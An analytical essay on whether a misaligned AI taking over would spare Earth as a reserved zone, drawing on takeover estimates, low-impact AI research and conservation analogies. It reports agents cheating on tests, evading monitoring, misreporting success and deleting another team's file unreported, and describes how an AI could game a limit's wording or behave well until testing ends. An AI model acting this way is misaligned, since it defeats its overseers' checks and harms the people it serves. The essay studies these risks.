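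One objection is that human kindness is an accident of evolution that came from caring for babies and trading favours in small groups. Christiano answers that AI training contains similar accidents. Companies train AIs to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and then reward them for behaving kindly. He sees almost no pressure against kindness, because such a small amount of it would hardly hinder an AI. But he accepts that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if its makers kept training it on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

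In a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a related reason for hope. Evolution couldn't aim human motives directly at spreading genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. An AI learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, so training can build its motives around them. Carlsmith doesn't think this is certain to happen, because an AI can understand kindness without caring about it. He also finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems are strange underneath.

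Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, but he thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause than any of three others. The most likely is a war between AIs. Weak AIs might also kill people to win power, for example by carrying out threats. Or an AI might have some other preference that conflicts with human survival, such as for turning Earth in particular into a data centre. Slight kindness would do little to prevent any of these, because in each case the AI would have to give up much more than a trillionth.

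Redwood Research's estimates are close to Christiano's. It expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. These figures rest partly on an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or from trade with other powerful beings who care about humans, such as aliens. A commenter on the post put the chance that AIs would care at all at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Estimates this far apart show how little evidence there is, and both are best read as opinions.

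### A small weight does not always buy a small share

Suppose an AI gives a weight *w* to what people want and 1 − *w* to its own projects. If it gains less from each extra unit of resources the more it already has, a simple formula for how much it values a division is

(1 − *w*) × ln(its own share) + *w* × ln(people's share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The division with the highest value gives people exactly *w* of the total. An AI with a weight of one trillionth would spend a trillionth of its resources on people, and a richer AI would give them more.

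But an AI might value its hundred-billionth star as much as its first. It would spare Earth only if it valued Earth more than whatever it could do with the 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth receives. Acquiring more stars would make that sunlight a smaller share of the AI's resources without making the AI more willing to give it up. Such an AI could prefer a universe with people in it, all else being equal, and still take the sunlight.

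The cheapness argument therefore needs an AI whose wants have diminishing returns, or one that objects to certain actions however much it would gain from them. Many people wouldn't kill a neighbour for an inheritance, however large. Carlsmith thinks safety should depend mainly on motives that make an AI reject harmful options, because such motives don't require it to share human goals exactly. An AI with such a motive would spare people even if Earth were all it had.

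Even a willing AI might neglect to spare a region. Redwood Research notes that people and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that require few resources and are unrelated to their main work. It considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely in an AI.

### What would the AI be kind to?

Soares agrees that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to give them what they want in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would do it that way. For example, an AI might grant every wish within a budget, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and it isn't obvious whether that would include letting the baby grow up.

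He also questions whether humans are a good example of slight kindness. If $5 would give all the fish what they want, he might pay it. But he wouldn't if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship, because that outcome fits better with the rest of his values. An AI could likewise spend the resources it sets aside for humans on something related to humans that it likes better. Needing few resources wouldn't protect humans from this, because altered humans might need no more.

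*Niceness is unnatural* adds that human niceness is full of detail. A very different mind that filled in those details differently might end up with something people wouldn't recognize as nice. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the same site as the car example, lists some possibilities. An AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as equal persons and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. The site offers these as examples, not predictions.

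Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to how the creature being helped reacts. If it hates the help, people usually try something else, and they don't need a complete theory of its interests to see that it doesn't want to die. This is a good answer to the cruder failures, such as killing people to replace them with happier ones. It is a weaker answer to slow change, where people accept every step and end up in a state they would have refused at the start. Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

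### How much people give up for nature

Human conservation is a useful test of premise 2, because it shows what one powerful species gives up for weaker ones. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* reports that the world spent $220 billion in 2023 on protecting, restoring and sustainably using nature. It puts the amount needed by 2030 at $571 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of world output. The 2023 spending was therefore about 0.2 per cent of world output, roughly two billion times a trillionth.

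This supports Christiano's claim that humans have far more than a millionth of kindness, though less strongly than the figure suggests. Much of the money goes to farming, wastewater and pollution control, which people pay for largely because they benefit. An AI that needs no clean water or fertile soil would have only kindness as a motive.

Generous spending on nature also hasn't stopped the damage. By UNEP's count, $7.3 trillion went to activities that directly harm nature in 2023, more than 30 times the spending that helps it. Most of the people who provide that money presumably want electricity, food and buildings, and the harm is a side effect. An agent can therefore be far kinder than the AI in Christiano's argument and still destroy much of what it cares about, if sparing those things conflicts with something the agent wants more.

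Price is the main difference between the two cases. Protecting nature properly would cost people hundreds of billions of dollars a year, whereas a trillionth of human resources is about $100 a year. If $100 a year could save every wild species, at least one of the world's eight billion people would pay it, even if almost everyone else was indifferent. AIs might vary as much in what they care about, unless most of them were copies of one system.

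People's choices about what to save are less encouraging. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also on If Anyone Builds It, argues that people conserve selectively, according to their other values. Pandas have passionate defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little notice. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. If they had the technology, they might also redesign the parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, at least so that the victims felt no pain.

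An AI with a similar urge to preserve might edit humans too. It might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find those parasites, and breed humans without loneliness or without music. Conservation already works partly like this. New Zealand is trying to save its native birds by exterminating the rats, stoats and possums that people brought there, including those in its national parks.

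But people, unlike stoats, can object. North Sentinel Island may be a closer precedent, since India leaves the islanders alone partly out of respect for what they have shown they want. An AI would need that sort of respect to spare Earth as a region, and enough of it to accept a large sacrifice early on.

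## What "leave it untouched" would mean as an instruction

Suppose the makers of an AI could give it any goal and be sure that it would pursue exactly that goal. If they wanted it to leave Earth alone while it got on with something else, they would still have to write this down. A natural way to do so is:

maximize U, subject to: effect on Z ≤ e

U is a score for what the AI is supposed to achieve, Z is the reserved zone, and e is the largest effect on Z that the AI's makers will accept. "Leave it untouched" sounds like e = 0.

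### Why the limit cannot be zero

When an AI moves an asteroid, it slightly changes the pull of gravity on every ocean on Earth. If it buys copper, the price rises for everyone else. If it lights up a distant moon, astronomers will notice, and a few will write different papers as a result. A limit of zero on such effects would rule out all of these actions and leave the AI with nothing it could do.

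In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) tried to define an AI that changes the world very little, and they regard the definition as the basic difficulty. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this should count as a high impact, because many minor things could have swung the election. They would count only predictable changes.

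That works for an AI with ordinary foresight. A superior optimizer would foresee more of the consequences of its actions, so more of them would count, and the same e would become stricter as the AI improved. The makers also have to choose a unit for e, such as degrees of warming or number of deaths, and the limit wouldn't cover harms that the unit doesn't measure, such as damage to forests.

### Three baselines and an epidemic

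An effect is a difference between the zone as it is and the zone as it would otherwise be, so the limit needs a baseline. In an invented example, ten million people live in the zone and catch a new virus from bats. The AI played no part in the outbreak but could end it in a day. If it does nothing, a million people will die. If nobody had ever built the AI, 200,000 would die, because people would still have the vaccine laboratories they closed when AI-made medicine became cheap.

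| Baseline | Deaths in the baseline | What a strict limit requires of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The zone as it was | 0 | Stop the epidemic, and every other change too |
| The zone had the AI not acted | 1,000,000 | Let the epidemic run |
| The zone had the AI not existed | 200,000 | Save 800,000 people and no more |

Using the zone's starting state as the baseline gives the kindest result here, but only because the AI would have to prevent any change, including births, elections and new buildings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this failure in a toy world where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. American parks made a similar mistake for decades by putting out natural fires,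 which let dead wood build up and made later fires worse.

If the baseline is what the zone would have been like had the AI not acted, the AI has to let a million people die. If its makers also rewarded it for ending the epidemic, it might collect the reward and then release the virus again, because the survivors would count as a lasting effect of its actions. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Their agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke as it would have if the agent had done nothing.

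Armstrong and Levinstein use the third kind of baseline. They would start the AI with a signal that has a tiny chance of failing, and compare the world in which the signal arrives with the world in which it doesn't. This makes sense for a machine that runs for a week. After a century, the zone in the world without the AI would contain different people, borders and wars, and nobody could check the AI's estimate of it. If the zone in that world had destroyed itself in a nuclear war, the instruction would be hard to interpret.

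The people in the zone presumably want the AI to stop the epidemic if they ask and otherwise stay away, but none of the three gives them that.

A fourth baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the AI has ended the epidemic, the next moment's baseline includes the survivors, so the AI has no reason to undo the rescue. But if the limit applies separately to each moment, small harms can add up. An AI allowed to clear 0.01 per cent of the remaining forest each day could clear 31 per cent of the forest in ten years. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate another flaw with an AI driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee over the passengers doesn't count as a side effect. Similarly, if an AI ran the zone's power grid, almost anything it did would be mild compared with the blackout that doing nothing would cause.

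### The shadow price of the limit

The shadow price of a limit is the gain from relaxing it by one unit. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 factories in orbit, and each adds one unit of heat to the zone unless the AI insulates it. Each factory produces 10 units of output, and insulating one uses up 2. If the limit is 100 units of heat, the AI insulates 900 factories and ends up with 10,000 − 1,800 = 8,200 units of output. If the limit were 101, it would insulate 899 and end up with 8,202, so the shadow price is 2 units of output per unit of heat.

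| Factories the AI could run | Output of each | Cost of insulating one | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Insulation is impossible | 1,000 |

The amount an AI would gain from relaxing the limit can rise or fall as the AI grows. A small AI never reaches the limit, so it would gain nothing. A larger AI does reach it, but better engineering then makes the limit easier to meet. If no engineering can prevent the AI's effect on the region, the gain from relaxing the limit rises with how much more the AI could produce without it. The gain also depends on the AI's goals, because an AI with diminishing returns benefits less from one more factory when it already has a million.

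An obedient AI keeps to the limit however much it gives up by doing so. But the more it gives up, the more reason it has to search for plans that satisfy the limit's wording and defeat its purpose. Suppose the makers defined heat as the average reading at 5,000 weather stations. The AI could cool the air around the stations and run 50 more factories uninsulated. If each of those factories is worth 1,000 to the AI, this trick is worth 50,000, and the AI would spend up to that much on finding it. If each is worth 0.1, the trick is worth 5, and the AI might never look for it. If the limit covered only the AI's own factories, it could instead pay another company to run the extra ones.

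Armstrong and Levinstein use a penalty instead of a limit. Their AI maximizes u − μR, where u is its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on impact. Unlike a limit, a penalty doesn't fix how much impact the AI can have. If each unit of impact gains the AI 1,000 and the penalty is only 500, it still does better by having more impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore cap the value of u. They also consider starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but conclude that this isn't especially safe. The AI might do nothing for a million steps and become dangerous at the next one, and there may be no safe setting in between.

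*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the trade-off by ranking caution and reversibility above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of either. But a strict ranking has the same problem as e = 0. If nearly every action has a slightly different effect, caution will determine nearly every choice and the task will only break ties. The makers could tell the AI to ignore small effects, but then they would have to define which effects count as small.

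### What impact measures count

To tell whether an AI has had a large effect, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that an AI can't gain much power without changing some of these facts.

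Such an AI would also refuse to deflect an asteroid from Earth, since that would change almost everything. Armstrong and Levinstein propose getting round this by building two AIs that each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at the asteroid. Each is designed to consider only the case where the other is switched off, in which the laser would miss and its own answer would change nothing. This fails if the AIs can see each other.

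Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, counts the options an agent loses. It compares every situation the agent could have brought about from the baseline with what it can still bring about, and averages the losses. Pushing a box into a corner loses more options than pushing it aside, so the agent pushes it aside even though that path is longer. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could restore the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases was no worse than breaking one. But relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of situations, which is practical only in toy worlds.

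Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces situations with a list of other goals. For each goal, it compares how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after waiting:

penalty = sum of |score attainable after acting − score attainable after waiting|

If an action changes the attainable scores on three goals from 10, 10 and 10 to 10, 4 and 13, the penalty is 0 + 6 + 3 = 9. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better at almost everything. In tests, five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect. The full method passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. A simpler version disabled the off-switch because it didn't look several steps ahead, and most of the effect came later.

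Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can do, which is a poor guide to what the people in a zone have lost. An AI that could rebuild any city from stored plans would keep most of its options even if it demolished Paris. Researchers also designed all these measures to keep an AI's impact small everywhere, whereas the proposals to reserve a region let its impact become enormous outside that region. The AI's makers could limit the list of facts to those about the zone, leaving out the moon Io. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an extremely powerful AI could set all the listed facts to whatever values it liked. Their method is meant to catch an AI before it becomes that powerful, but these proposals would allow the AI to become that powerful.

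Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed this work in *Low-impact agency* and found that a formal definition of low impact was still elusive. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the same ideas to agents built on language models. They note that attainable utility preservation gives no principled way to set the weight on the penalty and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their system has several weaker overseers score each action, and penalizes actions whose scores differ a lot from those of a safe default. The penalty rises after each violation and falls after safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate of violations close to a chosen target. This is useful for an agent that edits code thousands of times, but less so for protecting a planet, where a single violation could leave the system no chance to adjust.

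*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on agents that do one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. Among the favours designed as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 per cent of favours instead of 77.5.

### Boundaries between agents

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the researcher Andrew Critch divides the world into a living system's interior, its boundary and its environment. The boundary has an active part, through which the system acts, and a passive part, through which it perceives. A country's exports would pass through the active part and its incoming news through the passive part.

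Critch defines infiltration as influence that enters a system without passing through its perception. More exactly, it is the information that the present environment adds about the system's next internal state and actions when the present interior and boundary are already known. If infiltration is zero, the system makes its own decisions based on what it perceives. Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. For example, when two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, neither violates the other's boundary as long as each opens up by its own decision process.

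This handles the epidemic better than any of the baselines. The AI may send a vaccine if the people in the zone ask for one, and otherwise it stays out. But persuasion also works through perception, so an AI that talked a whole population into opening the zone might cause no infiltration at all, although the result would be a legal rollback. Blocking the Sun could also leave people free to decide how to respond, even though they would freeze. Critch addresses this by separately requiring that the environment stay hospitable enough for the system to survive, which brings back the question of how much change is too much.

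The boundary is also hard to define. Critch's definition uses a Markov blanket, a layer that screens the inside from the outside. According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a blanket made of fixed places can't easily follow a grasshopper that might hop either of two ways. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* makes a related objection, although its author later acknowledged that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption. The difficulty applies to a planet too, because Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes and would soon leave any fixed region of space that an AI was told to avoid. The makers would have to define the zone by what is in it, and then decide whether it includes a person who leaves.

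Another option is to let a court settle such questions. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes keeping an AI's goals separate from its safety constraints, and basing the constraints on rights against interference, such as the right to life. A system of adjudication would decide whether a given behaviour violates these rights, and the AI would learn to predict the rulings and drop any plan it expects to be rejected. This handles loose wording better than a longer definition would, because judges can rule on tricks that nobody thought of in advance, although they have to understand what the AI is proposing to do.

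### Rules written by ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He assumes the humans follow the ants' instructions, so any failure comes from the instructions.

In one story, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them at the last moment. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm.

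Stricter rules fail in another way, by blocking useful help. In a different story, humans may act only in ways that ants can recognize, a rule meant to prevent schemes like the anteater farms. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans lead infected ants away from the colony, but the rule forbids the antifungal drug that would cure them, and many colonies collapse.

In Conitzer's closest case to a reserved Earth, the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. To protect the ants, humans fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, while the ants stay on Earth and don't know that other planets exist. The ants are safe, unlike in most of the other stories. But they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, and under this rule they can't find out. Conitzer also doubts that anyone could neatly separate what may be changed from what may not.

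People are much better than ants at forming general concepts. They can forbid "anything that makes the air less breathable" without listing the methods, and an AI could explain its plans to them. Conitzer considers whether people, with help, could understand enough to weigh in usefully on an AI's decisions. He sees no good reason to be confident that they could, and points out that physicists still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. General rules about air, heat and light would probably still prevent many disasters. But they would fail to protect anything important in the zone that people had no word for yet, as the ants had none for the fungus.

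### How well present agents keep to rules

So far we have assumed that the AI obeys perfectly. Present agents don't, though some come close. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure, 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one failure, which resembles damage to somebody else's zone, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

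A rate of 0.8 per cent, though low for an office assistant, is high for a system protecting a planet. If runs were independent, the chance of 500 clean runs in a row would be 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent.

Runs are unlikely to be independent when agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. When agents saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected, 59 of 172 still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

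Suppose this clustering is complete, so that 500 agents always behave alike, and each cheats 0.8 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them stay honest is then 99.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if they acted independently. But in the remaining 0.8 per cent of cases all 500 cheat at once, so a long clean record is weak evidence about the next crisis.

Vaid also found reasons for hope. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. In one experiment, warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with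 one faulty test.

AI agents also break rules outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

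This is weak evidence about a reserved zone, and it could mislead in either direction. Some cheating probably comes from confusion about what the makers want, and a more capable AI might be less confused. But these figures count only the cheating that people or their tools recognized, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its own counts may miss cases. Code reviewers can usually recognize a cheat when they find one, whereas people guarding a zone might, like the ants, be unable to.

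An agent that cheats on a programming test also gains very little, only a pass mark, so these tests show how agents behave when they give up little by obeying the rule. Evaluators could learn more by keeping the rule fixed, gradually raising the gain from breaking it, and checking whether violations rise too. Even then, the largest gain they could offer would be far smaller than a planet, and an AI that wanted the planet would have good reason to behave well until the test was over.

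## Which boundary designs hold as the capability gap grows?

Nobody can yet confirm that an AI shares the purpose of its instructions, so people who wanted to reserve a region would probably look for other protection as well. Park services and writers on AI have between them devised eight main designs. People can remove whatever attracts the intruder, or choose the land it wants least. They can make the zone large, compact and buffered, or make it physically difficult to enter. They can post guards as strong as the intruder, or make the rule hard to change. They can also pay the intruder to stay out, or give it a motive of its own to leave the zone intact.

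Most of these designs act on one term of a slightly longer version of Becker's deterrence model, in which the intruder enters when

b > p × f + c + s

Here b is what the zone is worth to the intruder beyond what the same effort would earn it elsewhere, p × f is the expected penalty, c is the effort and losses involved in getting in, and s is whatever the intruder gains by staying out. Removing what the intruder wants from the zone, or choosing land it doesn't want, lowers b. Guards raise p × f, minefields raise c, and payments or a wish to leave the zone alone raise s. The size of the zone and the difficulty of changing the rule don't appear in the inequality, because size matters most against an intruder that does harm from outside, and a rule that is hard to change matters most against one that gets permission to enter.

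As an intruder becomes more capable, p × f and c usually both fall, so a design that relies on either has to keep improving to stay equally effective.

### Rhinos without horns

Poachers kill rhinos for their horns, and a vet can painlessly saw off most of a sedated rhino's horn. *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works in 11 reserves in and around Kruger National Park in South Africa. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there between 2017 and 2023, about 6.5 per cent of the population each year. The reserves spent about $74 million on protecting rhinos from 2017 to 2021, mostly on rangers, tracking dogs, cameras and other policing, and made more than 700 arrests. Over the seven years, vets dehorned 2,284 rhinos in eight of the reserves.

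Between 2019 and 2022, seven reserves each dehorned nearly all their rhinos within a month or two, which let Kuiper and colleagues compare poaching just before and just after. Poaching fell by about 78 per cent, with a plausible range of 38 to 92 per cent. The reserves dehorned at three different times, so some unrelated event is unlikely to have caused all the drops. Dehorning accounted for only 1.2 per cent of the spending.

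The researchers found no statistical evidence that any of the ten other measures reduced poaching. They caution that this doesn't prove policing is useless, because the data were sparse and each estimate is compatible with some benefit. But they also give reasons why policing might do little. Poachers often get bail, and corrupt staff tell them where the rangers and cameras are. The reserves dismissed 129 employees who had failed lie-detector tests.

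Dehorning rhinos would work equally well if poachers knew everything the rangers knew, because it removes the horn they want. Most other defences depend at least partly on the intruder's ignorance. For example, an insider can tell poachers how to avoid a camera. Defences like dehorning are therefore unusually promising against a more capable AI.

Dehorning has limits, though. Vets have to cut above the growth plate, which leaves 5 to 15 centimetres of horn. The horn grows back, so the reserves repeated the operation about every 18 months. Poachers still killed 111 dehorned rhinos, all but four of them in Kruger National Park in 2022 and 2023. Vets had recently dehorned only about half of the park's rhinos at that time, and poachers there killed dehorned and horned rhinos at similar rates.

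The stump left after dehorning is still worth taking if the risk is low. Suppose a whole horn is worth 100 and a stump 5. An expected penalty of 20 would deter a poacher from taking the stump but not the horn. A more capable poacher who reduced the expected penalty to 2 would take the stump too. Kuiper and colleagues similarly conclude that without any policing, poachers would probably have kept killing rhinos for the stumps and regrowth.

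Some poachers also seem to have moved to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, another South African park, where the rhinos still had horns. Nobody knows whether dehorning would work as well if there were no horned rhinos left to poach. The protection may depend partly on b being lower than it is for the alternatives, not just on b being low.

A cheaper approach is to leave the valuable resource in place but spoil it. Conservationists have injected rhino horns with pink dye and poison, but *Poaching Detection Technologies*, a survey of anti-poaching methods, cites research showing that the dye stays in the drill hole because the horn is too dense to absorb it. Traders can clean the horn and sell it as usual. Such a bluff is even less likely to work against an AI that could test the resource for itself.

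### What is the horn on Earth?

Whether people could dehorn Earth depends on what an AI would want from it. In the early years, the most attractive things on Earth are probably chip factories, data centres and power stations, because an AI could use them immediately. People could move these out of the zone, as *AI 2040* proposes for most industry. Residents could rebuild them, much as a horn grows back, so somebody would have to keep removing them.

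The next prize is matter. Earth's iron and silicon can't be separated from Earth, so people could at most make similar material easier to get elsewhere, for example by helping an AI build its first mines on asteroids. This lowers b without taking anything from the residents, and it is probably the best version of the design for a planet. It works as long as the alternatives last and the AI uses them instead of Earth. An AI that always wanted more material would use the asteroids first and Earth afterwards.

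Energy is even harder to remove. The sunlight that reaches Earth is valuable as a source of energy to both an AI and a forest, and removing it would freeze the planet.

The last thing an AI might gain by attacking people is freedom from rivals, since people could build a second AI to compete with it. To remove this motive, people would have to dismantle their chip factories and perhaps also destroy much of what they know about computing. They would lose a lot of medicine and science as well, and would have nothing left to guard the zone with and very little to trade. Because people could relearn how to build an AI, the first AI would want to check on them, which means sending inspectors into a zone it is supposed to leave alone.

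Removing what intruders want from a zone is harmless if the residents can do without it, and rhinos apparently can do without their horns. *Effects of dehorning on population productivity in four Namibia sub-populations* found no significant effect of dehorning on black rhinos' calf survival, lifespan or how often they gave birth, though the sample was small. Kuiper and colleagues add that dehorned rhinos may use space differently. People could probably manage without local chip factories too, if somebody outside the zone reliably sent them chips, but they couldn't manage without sunlight. As an AI became able to use more kinds of matter and energy, more of what people need would become valuable to it, and removing those things from the zone would do people more and more harm.

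### Unwanted, large and old

The best-known study of marine reserve design, *Global conservation outcomes depend on marine protected areas with five key features* (Edgar, Stuart-Smith and colleagues, 2014), used divers' counts of fish in 87 reserves around the world. The five features were a complete ban on fishing, good enforcement, an age of more than 10 years, an area of more than 100 square kilometres, and isolation by deep water or sand, which keeps reef fish from wandering out. Reserves with four or five of these had five times the large-fish biomass of fished coasts and fourteen times the shark biomass. But 59 per cent of the reserves had only one or two features, and their fish populations looked no different from those in fished waters.

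Rudd (2015), in *Pathways from marine protected area design and management to ecological success*, reanalysed the same data to find which combinations of features were enough for a good result. Isolation was by far the most important feature. A fishing ban and good enforcement were not enough on their own. The successful combinations accounted for less than 35 per cent of the good results, so much must depend on other factors.

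One of those things may be distance from people. The four entries in Rudd's data with all five features are around the remote islands of Cocos, Malpelo, the Kermadecs and Lord Howe. Two zones in the Galápagos had only one of the five features, a fishing ban, yet they got the highest possible score for total fish biomass. This looks much like residual siting. In New Caledonia, reefs more than 20 hours' travel from the main market had more top predators than even the country's oldest, largest and strictest reserve, according to *Marine reserves lag behind wilderness in the conservation of key functional roles*.

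Remoteness protects a reef only from boats that can't profitably reach it. *Human, Oceanographic and Habitat Drivers of Central and Western Pacific Coral Reef Fish Assemblages* reports that people affect fish far from where they live, presumably because some fishers are willing to make long trips. Faster or cheaper boats remove that protection. Distance therefore protects a reserved region less as the intruder becomes more capable, unless the intruder's greater reach also gives it better places to go.

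A later study in California found stronger evidence that the reserves themselves make a difference. *Conservation benefits of a large marine protected area network* (Smith, Lopazanski and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 reserves with nearby fished areas. In reserves that banned fishing, the species that people usually catch had roughly 60 per cent more biomass. The gap was wider in older reserves, which suggests that planners had not just picked places that were already full of fish. Habitat diversity also mattered. Size mattered less, perhaps because planners had made most of the reserves similar in size. The model explained only about 15 per cent of the variation, so planners can't rely on these factors alone to design a successful reserve.

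Earth would meet only some of the criteria on Edgar's list. It is well isolated, since its people and animals don't stray into space, and it is large if the zone includes the Solar System. An AI's instructions could include the ban. But the reserve would be new during what is probably its most dangerous period, and it would be poorly enforced.

### How fast a buffer has to grow

Large zones also protect their core from edge effects. In *The Chornobyl Exclusion Zone as a wildlife refuge* (2026), Kudrenko, Bischof and colleagues used camera traps to compare mammals around the ruined Ukrainian nuclear plant with those in smaller reserves and on unprotected land. Diversity was highest in the exclusion zone and a neighbouring reserve. The small reserves near the Belarusian border were about as diverse as the unprotected land around them, according to idw's *Wildlife in Chornobyl is changing its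 behaviour during Russian invasion* (2026). Kudrenko suggests that these reserves may be too small for wide-ranging animals.

The size of the region needed to protect a planet depends on what is outside it. The heat Earth receives from an industrial site falls with the square of the distance, so if industry at the boundary used a hundred times as much power, the boundary would have to be ten times farther away to keep Earth equally cool. A fixed buffer therefore protects Earth less as the AI's industry grows.

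If the zone includes the whole Solar System, waste heat stops being a problem. An AI that enclosed another star would give off roughly as much energy in waste heat as the star had given off as light, so Earth would receive no more energy from it than before. But the stars would slowly disappear from the night sky, which some people would consider a serious violation.

A large zone also gives some warning of an intrusion. A craft travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 17 days to reach Earth from the distance of Neptune, and a century from a boundary one light year away. The warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. But a bigger zone spreads its guards more thinly, since doubling the radius of a sphere quadruples the surface they have to watch.

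### Mines and radiation

Some of the world's most effective barriers to people protect nature unintentionally. Korea's Demilitarized Zone, 248 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, has separated North and South since 1953. *What can we learn from the five-year African swine fever epidemic in Asia?* describes the restricted land beside it as a paradise for wildlife. *Application of a Drone Magnetometer System to Military Mine Detection* gives an unofficial figure of a million landmines in the zone, which works out to about a thousand per square kilometre.

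Danger can deter development even after legal restrictions end. South Korea lifted its access restrictions on an area near the zone in 1990, but the area's closeness to North Korea still discouraged development, according to *Identifying Priority Habitats for Dung Beetle Conservation*.

The hazard at Chernobyl is radiation. After the 1986 accident, the authorities permanently moved 116,000 people out of a 4,200-square-kilometre area. *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl* reports that elk, deer and wild boar became about as common there as in four uncontaminated reserves, and that radiation had no visible effect on mammal numbers. Animals did well because the radiation kept people out and harmed animal populations less than people would have.

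Neither case shows what a hazard can do by itself. The Korean zone is empty partly because two rival armies of comparable strength also guard it. At Chernobyl the government restricts access, and Kudrenko and colleagues conclude that reserves work best when somebody actively enforces such restrictions.

A hazard also keeps out only those who mind it enough to stay away. Russian troops crossed the Chernobyl zone in 2022 because it lay on a short route to Kyiv. AlphaGalileo's *Wildlife in Chornobyl is changing its behaviour during Russian invasion* reports that cameras recorded fewer roe deer and more red deer as the conflict intensified. In Korea, researchers now look for the mines with drones, which can fly over a minefield safely, and each new machine of this kind lowers c.

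Earth's natural barriers, the strongest of which is gravity, would weaken in the same way. Taking the planet apart would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules. At the rate people use energy today, that would take nearly 400 billion years. An AI with the Sun's entire output could do it in about a week.

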